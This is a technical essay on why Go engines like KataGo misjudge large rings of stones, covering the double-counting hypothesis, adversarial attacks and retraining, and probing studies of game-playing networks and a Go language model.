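David Wu has proposed the most specific explanation of why KataGo misjudges rings. He thinks the network counts a group's liberties and eyes by passing running totals from stone to stone. On a ring, the totals would go around and count the same liberties and eyes again, so a group with one eye could look as if it had two. The idea fits the paired boards, because a single gap would stop the totals from going around. But nobody has found such a total inside a network, and an engine built without convolutions has the same weakness.

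### Passing totals along a chain

Convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, so Wu compares counting along a chain to a game of telephone. In his example, a stone in a row running west to east has one liberty, to its north. If a total of three arrives from the east and a total of one from the west, the layer adds the stone's liberty to each, sending four on to the west and two on to the east. The stone's own count is the two incoming totals plus its own liberty, or 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Because the two totals stay separate, a liberty counted from the east is not counted again from the west.

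This also works if the chain branches, because every branch has an end. Each stone has the right count once the totals from all the ends have reached it. An empty point that touches several stones needs a correction, which a layer can usually make locally.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes a forum post by Wu that describes the method as walking along the group in every direction and counting until there is nowhere left to go. Because a ring has no ends, the walk never stops on one.

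An ordinary program avoids the problem by keeping a list of the points it has visited. A network would need something equivalent, such as a record of where each part of the total came from. Wu argues that this would take up capacity and be harder to learn, for little benefit. He estimates that large rings that are not safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. Even then, the ring is often alive, so the wrong count still leads to the right answer. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape.

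Passing on the largest value instead of adding, as chain pooling does, would avoid double counting, but it can't tell one eye from two.

### A ring of 24 stones

A toy calculation illustrates how large the error could become. It is not a description of what any network has been shown to compute. Number the stones in order, write cᵢ for the number of liberties next to stone i, and assume that no liberty touches two stones. After t steps in both directions, the count at stone i is

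Cᵢ(t) = cᵢ + Σ (cᵢ₋ₖ + cᵢ₊ₖ), summed over k from 1 to t.

On an open line, the terms beyond the ends are zero. On a ring of N stones the numbering wraps round, so the stone after the last is the first again. Each of the L liberties then enters the counts 2t + 1 times altogether, and the average count is

L(2t + 1) / N.

If a group of 24 stones, enough for the outline of a 7 by 7 square, has one liberty each at the 6th, 12th and 18th stones, the correct count is three.

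| Steps | Average count on an open line | Average count on a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 23 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 10.1 |

The last row corresponds to 20 residual blocks, or 40 convolutions. The ring's average rises above three at step 12, when the totals travelling in opposite directions first overlap on the far side.

In this scheme, no number of steps gives the correct count for both a line and a ring of N stones. Information needs N − 1 steps to get from one end of the line to the other. A network deep enough to take that many steps would get an average of L(2N − 1)/N on the ring, which is almost twice the correct number.

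The overcount shrinks as the ring gets longer. After 40 steps, the count includes each liberty 3.4 times on average in a ring of 24 stones, but only 1.35 times in a ring of 60. If double counting were the only problem, a network of fixed depth should make its worst mistakes on medium-sized rings. Real networks may not follow this pattern, since each layer has its own weights and could learn to stop adding.

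### Eyes or liberties

Wu advises anyone probing a network for double counting to start with eyes. If a 24-stone ring has one eye, and the network passes on eye counts in the same way, every stone has counted that eye at least twice after 24 steps. Groups with two or more eyes are alive almost regardless of what surrounds them, and this holds in nearly all the training games. A count of two would therefore lead the network to predict with high confidence that the ring is safe.

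The effect of overcounting liberties depends on the rest of the board. A group with ten liberties and no eyes is still dead if all the groups around it have two eyes, because the opponent can fill the liberties one by one. Training also gives networks little guidance on unusually large counts, so they might respond to them differently from one another. Fights usually depend on fighting liberties, which have no single correct value to compare with the network's count. Eyes are easier because the count only has to distinguish none, one, and two or more.

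KataGo's input also makes eyes a better candidate than liberties for double counting. The liberty planes listed in Wu's paper go up to three liberties, so KataGo has to count a chain's literal liberties itself only when there are at least four. None of the other planes gives the number of eyes. KataGo would receive the correct liberty count for the toy ring, so that example applies more directly to Leela Zero, which would have to work out the count.

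But KataGo also misjudges rings with fewer than four liberties. In the games it lost to the cyclic adversary, its predicted chance of winning often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. If the ring was a single chain, the input had by then marked it as having three liberties, then two, while KataGo still predicted a win, so miscounting literal liberties can't explain the error. The network could still be miscounting eyes or fighting liberties. It could also be miscounting the liberties of a ring made of several chains, because the input only gives a count for each chain separately.

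The input contains one clue about eyes, a mark on unconditionally alive areas. A doomed ring never has this mark, but many living groups don't have it either, so its absence doesn't show that the ring is in danger.

Rings without eyes could help separate the two versions of the hypothesis. If the network double counts only eyes, closing a ring should matter most when the group has one eye or a space that might become one, because a group without eyes has none to count twice. If it double counts liberties, closing a ring should also change the evaluation when the group has no eye space. No one seems to have published this comparison.

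### The evidence for double counting

The best evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappears when someone breaks the ring. One poster doubted the hypothesis because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success on them points to the ring as the cause.

Wu's edited positions also rule out a simpler explanation, that KataGo treats any surrounded group as dead. He put a crosscut in the ring, a square of four stones in which each colour holds one diagonal. Neither colour's stones connect there, so the ring is broken but the group inside still can't escape. KataGo evaluated these positions correctly, though that doesn't show the network is adding anything up.

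The other engines that Wu tried make the same mistake, and one of the researchers behind the cyclic attack said a video shows the Chinese engines Golaxy and FineArt making it too. This suggests a common cause, but it may not be convolutions, because the engines Wu tested also learned from self-play, where large rings are rare.

Leela Zero provides more direct evidence of miscounting. Its GitHub issue 877 collects positions where the network fails to detect that a large chain is in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. Since Leela Zero receives no liberty counts as input, the mistake must come from its own computation. Wu concludes that such networks accumulate heuristics that nearly always work and never learn a general algorithm.

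But this evidence doesn't fit double counting well. Wu describes the troublesome groups as large and often shaped like sea urchins, with many branches and not necessarily any ring. Passing totals along branches should give the right count, so Leela Zero seems to have other problems with counting, perhaps because information has to travel too far or because it was trained on too few such groups. Wu also found that supplying liberty counts as input removed these blind spots, as far as he could tell. KataGo receives those counts and still misjudges rings, which is another reason to suspect that the problem is with eyes.

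Wu was more than 70% confident in a broad version of the claim, that the combination of convolutional networks and too few examples is the main reason for the weakness, even if the details of the counting are wrong. He called the more specific idea, that networks learn a sum that works only without rings, a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

To test for these totals directly, one could train a per-point probe on Leela Zero to read liberty counts from ordinary chains, then apply it layer by layer to a long line and a ring with the same number of stones and liberties. If the network double counts, the probe's reading should level off on the line but keep rising on the ring. The same experiment with eyes would be easier to interpret, for the reasons Wu gives.

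### Mistakes in the other direction

Double counting should make a network overestimate how safe a ring is. But a participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed out that, with rings, the network mistakes wins for losses as well as losses for wins. He compared this to ladders, where a network that hasn't learned the concept may start ladders that fail and also try to escape ladders that work.

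A network that mistakes a win for a loss could still be double counting if the ring belongs to its opponent. In the thread's example, KataGo failed to kill a large adversary group in a position with circular shapes. If that group was a ring, overcounting its liberties or eyes would explain why KataGo left it alone. It would be stronger evidence against double counting if networks often judged living rings to be dead.

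In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that could cause this error. The rule is that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. It can fail on a ring. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two chains meet only at two eyes that both look false. Each chain has both eyes as liberties, so an opponent who plays in one captures nothing, and the group is alive. A network that relied on the rule would classify both eyes as false and might predict that the group is dead.

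The two explanations predict opposite judgments of this shape. Adding up eyes around the ring would correctly make a two-headed dragon look safe, while the rule about diagonal points would make it look dead. Wu has said that networks often misjudge two-headed dragons, but not in which direction. In the interview he says that people are not entirely sure why neural networks misjudge rings, and he doesn't mention counts being added up around them. A network could use both shortcuts, so there may be no single explanation for all its mistakes about rings.

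### A Go engine without convolutions

If the weakness came from convolutions passing information step by step, an engine that passed information differently might not have it. When Wu proposed his hypothesis, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo with a vision transformer, in which attention can connect any two points within one layer.

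Their network had 16 layers and trained on self-play games for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, but with 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, rates it just below superhuman with that many visits.

At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary that Tseng and colleagues had fine-tuned against it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. This adversary loses to amateur humans, so it couldn't have won by playing better Go. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

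Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions don't cause the mistake, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. They suspect self-play, because the network plays only against an opponent that evaluates positions the same way, and may never explore the positions that would expose the mistake.

Their result is strong evidence against the idea that the weakness requires convolutions, but weaker evidence against double counting. Attention can reach across the board, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the group. It could do this by following connections from stone to stone, and could add up liberties or eyes along the way. Attention takes averages because its weights at each point sum to one, but it can still be used to add, since an average over two neighbours is half their sum. A transformer could therefore learn the same shortcut if the shortcut rarely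 hurt its play in the training games.

The best-supported part of Wu's broad explanation is the shortage of examples. Combining convolutions with transformer blocks may still help somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite a network with both that was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, though it was still vulnerable.

### Training on more rings

If rings are too rare in the training games, adding more of them should help. After about two months of starting a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, Wu reported that many of its predictions had shifted dramatically and that the improvement showed no sign of slowing. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, the December 2023 network never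 lost to that adversary.

They then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also ran nine rounds of their own training, alternately strengthening a KataGo network and its adversary. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The table shows how the resulting networks did against new attacks that used rings.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
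|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI. Retraining made the attack harder, especially when the network could search more. But the final adversary of the nine rounds needed only 26% as much computation as the network it attacked, and the separate adversary needed less than 5%.

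One possible reason for these failures is forgetting. Another participant in the discussion of Wu's hypothesis imagined a network that learns to avoid rings in one corner, then loses to rings in another, and forgets how to avoid the first while learning to avoid the second. Tseng and colleagues found no such cycle. With at least 16 visits, each retrained network usually beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to new kinds of ring. It probably kept beating the earlier adversaries because its training data still included games from every previous round.

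The new attacks look much like the old ones to people. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and especially the group inside it, but this made little difference to how difficult the positions were for humans. If retraining had taught the network to count each liberty and eye once, these changes should have made little difference to the network either. It seems more likely that retraining taught the network how certain kinds of ring fight turn out and left the faulty counting method in place.

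The attack on the May 2024 network used larger, more elongated rings than the original attack. In the toy calculation, larger rings produce smaller overcounts, so double counting alone wouldn't explain why the adversary switched to them. The network's earlier training on smaller rings is a better explanation. Larger rings might also require more layers to recognise, whether or not the network double counts.

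*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes another variation that the separately trained adversary found. The adversary gets the network to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent takes one of the points, the owner takes the other and connects. A ring built this way can consist of several chains, so KataGo's liberty planes never give the liberty count for the whole ring.

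Wu has replied that it matters little which variation an adversary finds, because there are so many. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's connections may be solid or loose, and it may or may not be racing against another group outside. These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 kinds of fight, before considering ko, the size of the ring or the number of liberties on each side. Self-play teaches a network a lot about ordinary capturing races, but Wu thinks too little of this carries over to rings, and an adversary only needs to find one kind of fight that the network handles badly.

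That is a good explanation of why adding examples helps without solving the problem, but the poor carry-over still needs explaining. If a network represented the correct number of liberties and eyes for each group, much of what it had learned about ordinary races should also apply to rings. A wrong count would explain why it doesn't, but so would a more general failure to recognise a ring as a group like any other.

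KataGo also has weaknesses unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues found what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when he changes the repetition rule, even though the rule in force is part of its input. Double counting can't explain this mistake, but the mistake fits Wu's wider view that networks rely on shortcuts that fail in rare cases.

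### Whether KataGo still misjudges rings

In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He attributes this to the examples added to its training. But he calls the underlying problem unsolved and expects the network to still fail on some combinations of a large enough ring and an awkward fight.

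Go networks also still had more general trouble with large groups in 2025. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page says that they already struggle in positions with very large groups or capturing races, and warns that a six-block network posted that April may be unusually weak there because it has too few layers to take in the whole board.

The interview appeared before KataGo's move to transformers. KataGo's training site doesn't mention how the new networks handle rings, and there seems to be no published test. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat is a poor guide, because it was weaker than comparable convolutional networks and had learned only from its own games. KataGo's transformers may do better because they have years of training data that include ring positions. The latest main KataGo network with a published win rate against a ring attack is still the one from May 2024.

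## Whether a decodable concept is used in play: Hex, chess and language models for Go

Most experiments on Go networks show only that a concept can be decoded from the activations, not that the network uses it. Du's patching of channel 118 in Leela Zero is an exception, but nobody has published a comparable result for liberties, eyes or the status of groups in a full-board network. Researchers studying other games and tasks have tested both whether a probe can decode a concept and whether the model uses it, and the two results often differ.

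### How a network can hold information without using it

Suppose that one layer of a Go network holds two numbers for a chain, its literal liberties a and its fighting liberties b, and that later layers give a defensive move the score

s = 5 − 2b.

A probe could read *a* perfectly, but overwriting *a* would not change the score, which depends only on *b*. The two numbers are equal in most positions, so a probe trained to predict fighting liberties could put all its weight on *a* and still do well. The skip connections in a residual network make it likely that unused values like *a* persist.

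Real probes seem to draw on both information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects truth and falsehood in a language model's activations. They broke the activations down into thousands of recurring features. Of the 100 features that counted most for the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

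Huang and Chang (2025) found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that the layer matters too, in a task quite close to counting liberties. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten objects in simple images until it made no mistakes on test images. They then took an image with two objects, removed one, and patched activations between the two versions. In the middle layers, copying the remaining object's activations from the two-object version into the one-object version changed the answer from one to two, even though both images contain that object. Linear probes recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the objects' activations with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those activations had no effect.

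The final-layer result partly reflects the architecture. This type of vision transformer takes its answer from one summary token, so the objects' activations stop affecting the answer once that token contains the relevant information. Leela Zero's policy head reads every point of the board, so late activations at a chain can still influence the move directly. The middle-layer result is more worrying for research on Go, because the network may be counting liberties in a layer where a liberty probe does badly.

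In other cases, a model does use the information a probe can read. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of Othello moves. A nonlinear probe recovers the contents of individual squares from its middle layers with an error rate of about 2%. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board.

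Edits of this kind are evidence that a representation influences the output, but they don't show how. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit can alter several features at once, or change the output by a route that has little to do with the intended concept.

### Useless moves in Hex

A less invasive approach is to probe for a concept and separately test whether the program's moves are consistent with the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) does this for Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Connection matters as much in Hex as in Go, but Hex has no captures and therefore no liberties.

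Their program learned from self-play the same way AlphaGo Zero did. Its network had eight layers of 512 neurons, and the program searched 64 positions per move on a 9 by 9 board. They tested nine concepts. Seven are useful shapes, such as the bridge, in which two stones can connect through either of two empty cells, much like a bamboo joint in Go. The other two are cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever player fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

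Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. On boards without the concept, they scattered the stones that would have formed the shape, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting stones. They also trained a control probe on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. The shuffled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex shapes, so the difference in accuracy should reflect the network's knowledge of the game.

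The behavioural test uses 100 boards per concept. If the concept is a useful shape, the opponent attacks it in a position where only the right reply wins. If the concept is a dead or captured cell, the program plays the game out against itself and fails if either side fills the cell.

By the end of training, the program could use all seven useful shapes to win. Its behaviour began to improve about halfway through, before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the right replies first and the network then learned them from it. Because the program was also searching, its early improvement doesn't show that the network used concepts it had not yet represented. A test of a Go network's own concepts should therefore use one visit per move.

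The program seems to recognize useless cells without using that knowledge in play. The probes could detect these cells to some extent, but at the end of training the program still filled one in 25% of the tests. This interpretation calls for caution, partly because the probes did worse on these cells than on the useful shapes, so the network may not have represented them well. A wasted move also often carries no penalty, because the training formula rewards winning, however long it takes, and a player who is already certain to win or lose can fill a dead cell without changing the result. In one won position, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

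AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero are also trained to win regardless of how. If a probe of Leela Zero detects that a group is in danger and the network plays elsewhere, the network may not be using that information to choose its move, or it may be so far ahead that it can win without the group. Only positions where the group decides the game can distinguish between these explanations.

Lovering and colleagues also compared layers, more cleanly than Tomlin and colleagues could with words from comments, by using the same shapes in two situations. The best probes were in the last layers when a shape was connected to the edges of the board, so that using it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it was not. One explanation they suggest is that a winning connection requires information from more of the board, and another is that late layers are closer to the choice of move. Distance across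 the board can't be the reason on its own, because every neuron in this network's first layer can read the entire board, but it would be a third possible explanation in a convolutional Go network.

Their study compared average probe accuracy with average behaviour but did not check whether the program failed on the same boards as the probe, which matters a great deal for predicting mistakes. For example, the probe and the program could each be right on 90 of 100 boards. With those same averages, both would fail on about one board if their errors were unrelated, but they could fail on the same ten if every playing mistake came from a failure to recognise the shape.

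### Chess concepts by layer and training stage

The chess network that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* is much closer to a Go network. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi and Go by the same method. Its chess network had 20 residual blocks with 256 channels, built from the same 3 by 3 convolutions.

McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on every block at many stages of training. They took some labels from the formulas that an older version of the chess engine Stockfish used to evaluate positions, and wrote rules to produce 116 others. They limited how many activations each probe could use, and compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw input and probes trained to predict random targets.

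Many concepts became easier to decode starting around training step 32,000 of a million, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Linear probes predicted whether the opponent threatened checkmate steadily better in deeper layers. Probe scores for threats in general and for the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Either the network used this information for something else and discarded it, or it re-encoded the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. In Go, a liberty count could likewise be easy to read only until the network has identified which groups are in danger, so a low score in the last layer would not show that the network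 had never computed the count.

Among the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's score, 12 rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network does. The probe's scores differed from Stockfish's because the label measured something slightly different from what the network had computed. The difference between literal and fighting liberties could produce the same kind of mismatch.

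Chains make Go harder to probe than chess. McGrath and colleagues note that convolutions need several layers to follow a bishop's diagonal, so a probe can detect short-range captures earlier than long-range ones. But a bishop moves at most seven squares in a straight line, which four residual blocks can cover. A Go chain can be much longer and have any shape, so the layer where a probe can first read its liberties should vary far more.

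McGrath and colleagues don't claim that AlphaZero uses these concepts, because their probes measure only correlation. They explain that it is hard to test this by changing the position. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Go has the same difficulty, because taking a liberty from a chain requires adding a stone, which has liberties of its own and may threaten something else. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but can put the network into a state that no real position produces.

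### Removing a concept from a chess network

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), measured a concept's importance by how much Elo a modern version of Stockfish lost when trained without it. They retrained the engine's evaluation network six times, each time discarding every training position that showed one concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions.

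| Concept missing from the training positions | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| only one side has both bishops | 21.7 |
| only one side has both rooks | 11.7 |
| only one side has both knights | 10.0 |
| each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

They made up the last concept to be irrelevant, and its effect was not statistically significant.

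Probes on the fully trained network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well. But leaving out the bishop pair reduced playing strength about twice as much as leaving out the knight pair, which agrees with standard chess teaching. The probe results alone would not have shown this difference in importance.

Retraining also showed why the probes could be misleading. When Pálsson and Björnsson removed the queen or the bishop pair from training, the corresponding probe became noticeably less accurate. For the less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same, even though the retrained network had never learned from a position with the concept. The pieces are in the input and the probe read only the second layer, so it could probably detect which side had two knights without any help from the network's training.

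Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss of strength. The drop in accuracy after removal correlated at 0.83, or 0.92 with a neural-network probe. Predictions of the Elo loss based on that drop were off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 9.6 for predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy alone. With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the ranking of the methods is tentative. Removing positions may also have kept the network from learning other things from them.

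A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so it must have been possible to recover from those numbers whether White had a queen. But as the reconstruction improved, the linear probe got worse at detecting the queen, while a neural-network probe did much better.

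These chess concepts depend mostly on which pieces are on the board, which a linear probe can approximate by summing over squares. It can't count a chain's liberties that way, because the count depends on which stones are connected. Good accuracy on liberties in Leela Zero would therefore mean more than good accuracy on the knight pair does in Stockfish. The chess result applies fully to KataGo, though, because KataGo receives liberty counts of up to three as input.

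Repeating the removal experiment for atari would be impractical, since ataris are so common that a network trained without them would hardly be playing Go. Rings are a better candidate because there are versions of KataGo from before and after its training included selected ring positions. One could compare how well a probe decodes a ring's status from each version.

### A winning line that the network computes but does not play

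A network can also use a concept and still make the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found correct moves that Leela Chess Zero ranked first in its middle layers but lower in later layers. They collected 8,648 of these cases, which they call forgotten puzzles, and asked whether the network had looked ahead or had preferred the right move by chance for a few layers.

The network had looked ahead in these puzzles, where the winning line has at least three moves (the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next one). Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect on the first move's probability.

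The information can matter without deciding the outcome. In one example, Sandmann and colleagues cut a single attention connection that carries information from the third move back to the first, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The connection had been multiplying the correct move's odds by about six, but something else in the network favoured another move even more strongly.

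They think this is a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When they altered the activations at layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but the intervention did more than recover answers that some layer had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also led the network to solve about a third of those for which no layer had previously found the answer, and it caused 129 new failures. It seems to have made the network more aggressive overall, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices.

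Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally generates Leela's training targets, and its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting. The network was probably trained on too few such positions, which is also the best-supported explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings.

The two failures differ, however. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the chess network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose, so the problem lay in the choice of move. KataGo's forecast of the winner is also badly wrong when it has a doomed ring, so a preference that affects only its choice of moves can't explain the error. The ring's correct status might still exist in an earlier layer, before the input to both heads, and a probe could look for it there.

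In Go, a probe may correctly classify a group as endangered while the network plays elsewhere. The network may not have used this information, or it may have used it but other factors outweighed it. Patching can distinguish these cases, because even a slight change in the probability of the saving move would show that the network used the information. The chess network is a transformer, so findings about its attention connections may apply better to KataGo's newer networks than to Leela Zero.

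### Recognising atari and choosing the move

Language models can name concepts, so researchers can compare a concept with a move without a probe. The Go language model LoGos plays well but explains its moves much less reliably. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, asked strong amateurs to rate 226 of its answers. The raters judged 218 of the moves good. Of the explanations for those moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong, sometimes because LoGos misused Go terms.

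*TsuGO* (2026), which tests language models on life-and-death problems, includes an informal check of LoGos on a single problem. LoGos answered with an ordinary whole-board move and missed the solution.

The October 2026 experiments on atari were more systematic. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* used paired boards, on which the fine-tuned LoGos often failed to distinguish an atari from a harmless move, and also tested whether the model could assess the value of an atari. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which lets the player keep the initiative. Many ataris are sente, but if the threatened stones are worth little, the opponent can give them up and play somewhere more valuable.

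The test used three kinds of position. In X, move A is an atari that the opponent must answer. Y is paired with X, but A is not an atari there. In Z, A is an atari that the opponent should ignore. Each position also has a good alternative move, B. The model gave each move a Go term and an estimate of the winning chances. A move counted as preferred if the model put its winning chances above 50% and the other move's below 50%.

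| Position | KataGo's winning chances after A | KataGo's winning chances after B | Model prefers A, having called it atari | Model prefers A, having called it something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, atari that needs an answer | 48.0% | 52.9% | 96.0% | 40.9% |
| Y, no atari | 4.6% | 48.6% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Z, atari that can be ignored | 3.8% | 47.9% | 73.1% | 26.3% |

The model tended to prefer a move labelled as atari even when the label was false or the atari was a mistake. When it had a preference, it usually ranked a third, clearly bad move below the good ones, so it wasn't judging moves at random. It seems to have associated atari with good moves without learning when an atari is good.

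These percentages come from few positions. Nearly half of the winning chances in the fine-tuning data were below 1% or above 99%, and the model's estimates were similarly extreme, so both moves often fell on the same side of 50%. The model had a preference between A and B in only about 87 of the 1,000 Y positions, and was right in about 17. In Z, it had a preference in about 45 of the 500 positions.

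The experiment doesn't show that the label caused the preference. Something else could cause both, such as a bias toward moves that touch the opponent's stones. But the model writes the term before its estimate of the winning chances, so the term could influence the estimate directly. A simple test would be to replace "atari" with another term by hand and let the model continue from there.

The results are weak evidence of how well convolutional networks recognise atari, because LoGos takes the moves and the board as text and has to learn which points are neighbours, while a convolution has that built in. The distinction between recognising an atari and evaluating it correctly still applies to convolutional networks. If a probe finds atari in Leela Zero, one could run the network on positions like X, Y and Z and see whether its preference for A follows the probe's output or the real value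 of the move.

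## Testing whether a probe predicts mistakes in life-and-death positions

A probe for life and death would be most useful if it could predict which groups a network will misplay. Testing this requires comparing the probe's reading with the engine's move for each group, which Lovering and colleagues did not do in their Hex study. The methods for this experiment already exist, but researchers developed most of them for other games and tasks.

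### Labels that don't come from an engine

The labels have to come from rules and proofs rather than from a strong engine, which may be wrong about the groups that matter for this test.

A program can count literal liberties exactly, so they make a good first target and a check that the whole setup works. With KataGo, the test should use only chains with at least four liberties, because the network's input already includes the lower counts.

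For life and death, the cheapest labels come from Benson's 1976 test, which finds groups that survive even if their owner always passes. To apply it to Black, divide all the points without black stones into connected regions, which may contain white stones. A region is vital to a black chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The test starts with all the black chains and all the regions, and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

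1. Remove every chain that has fewer than two vital regions left.
2. Remove every region that borders a removed chain.

Any chains that remain are unconditionally alive.

In the earlier corner position with the false eye, Black has one chain on A2, B2, C2 and B1 and a separate stone on D1, and D2 is white. The regions are A1, C1 and the rest of the board. The rest of the board isn't vital to either chain, because most of its empty points touch no black stone. A1 is vital to the four-stone chain, and C1 is vital to both. The D1 stone therefore has only one vital region, so step 1 removes the stone. Step 2 removes the region C1 because it borders D1. The four-stone chain now has only A1, so the next round removes that chain too, leaving none. If D2 is black instead, all six stones form one chain with two vital regions, and the test correctly finds that it is alive.

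The test also handles the two-headed dragon, because both eyes are vital to both chains. A network that relied on the rule about diagonal points would label this shape differently, so the shape is a useful test case.

Failing Benson's test doesn't make a group dead. If a group's only eye space is four empty points in a row, it has one region and fails, but its owner can always answer an attack by splitting the space into two eyes. Groups like this need a solver. The one that Shih and colleagues used takes a set of target stones and searches for a way to make at least one of them unconditionally alive, while the attacker tries to capture them all. Running a solver twice on each group, with a different side moving first each time, gives the label:

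| Owner moves first | Attacker moves first | Label |
|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | alive |
| lives | dies | unsettled |
| dies | dies | dead |

The fourth combination would indicate a labelling mistake, because an owner who lives when the attacker moves first could also live when moving first, by passing.

With a limit of five minutes per problem, the better version of the solver left 23 of 106 problems unsolved. Leaving such groups out would be safer than guessing, although it makes the test set easier than real play. In all the problems that Shih and colleagues describe in detail, the player's goal is to live. Proving that a group dies may take longer, because the search has to refute every attempt to save it. The experiment should also leave out groups that depend on ko, as *TsuGO* does, and groups in seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own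 stones. A group in seki lives without ever becoming unconditionally alive. At five minutes per run, labelling 1,000 groups would take at most about a week on a single graphics card.

A small variant of Go could provide many more labels. In 7 by 7 Killall-Go, White wins by making one living group anywhere on the board, and Black wins by killing everything. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes the whole game as a life-and-death problem and uses a solver's published solution trees for 16 openings, each containing many positions with a proven result. KataGo could evaluate these positions directly, since by default about 1% of its training games are on 7 by 7 boards. But the board is too small to test whether information travels far enough across it.

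### What the probe reads

The main probe should be linear and classify one chain from each labelled group as alive, unsettled or dead, so that a group of six chains doesn't count six times. Training a separate probe on each layer would show where the status first becomes readable.

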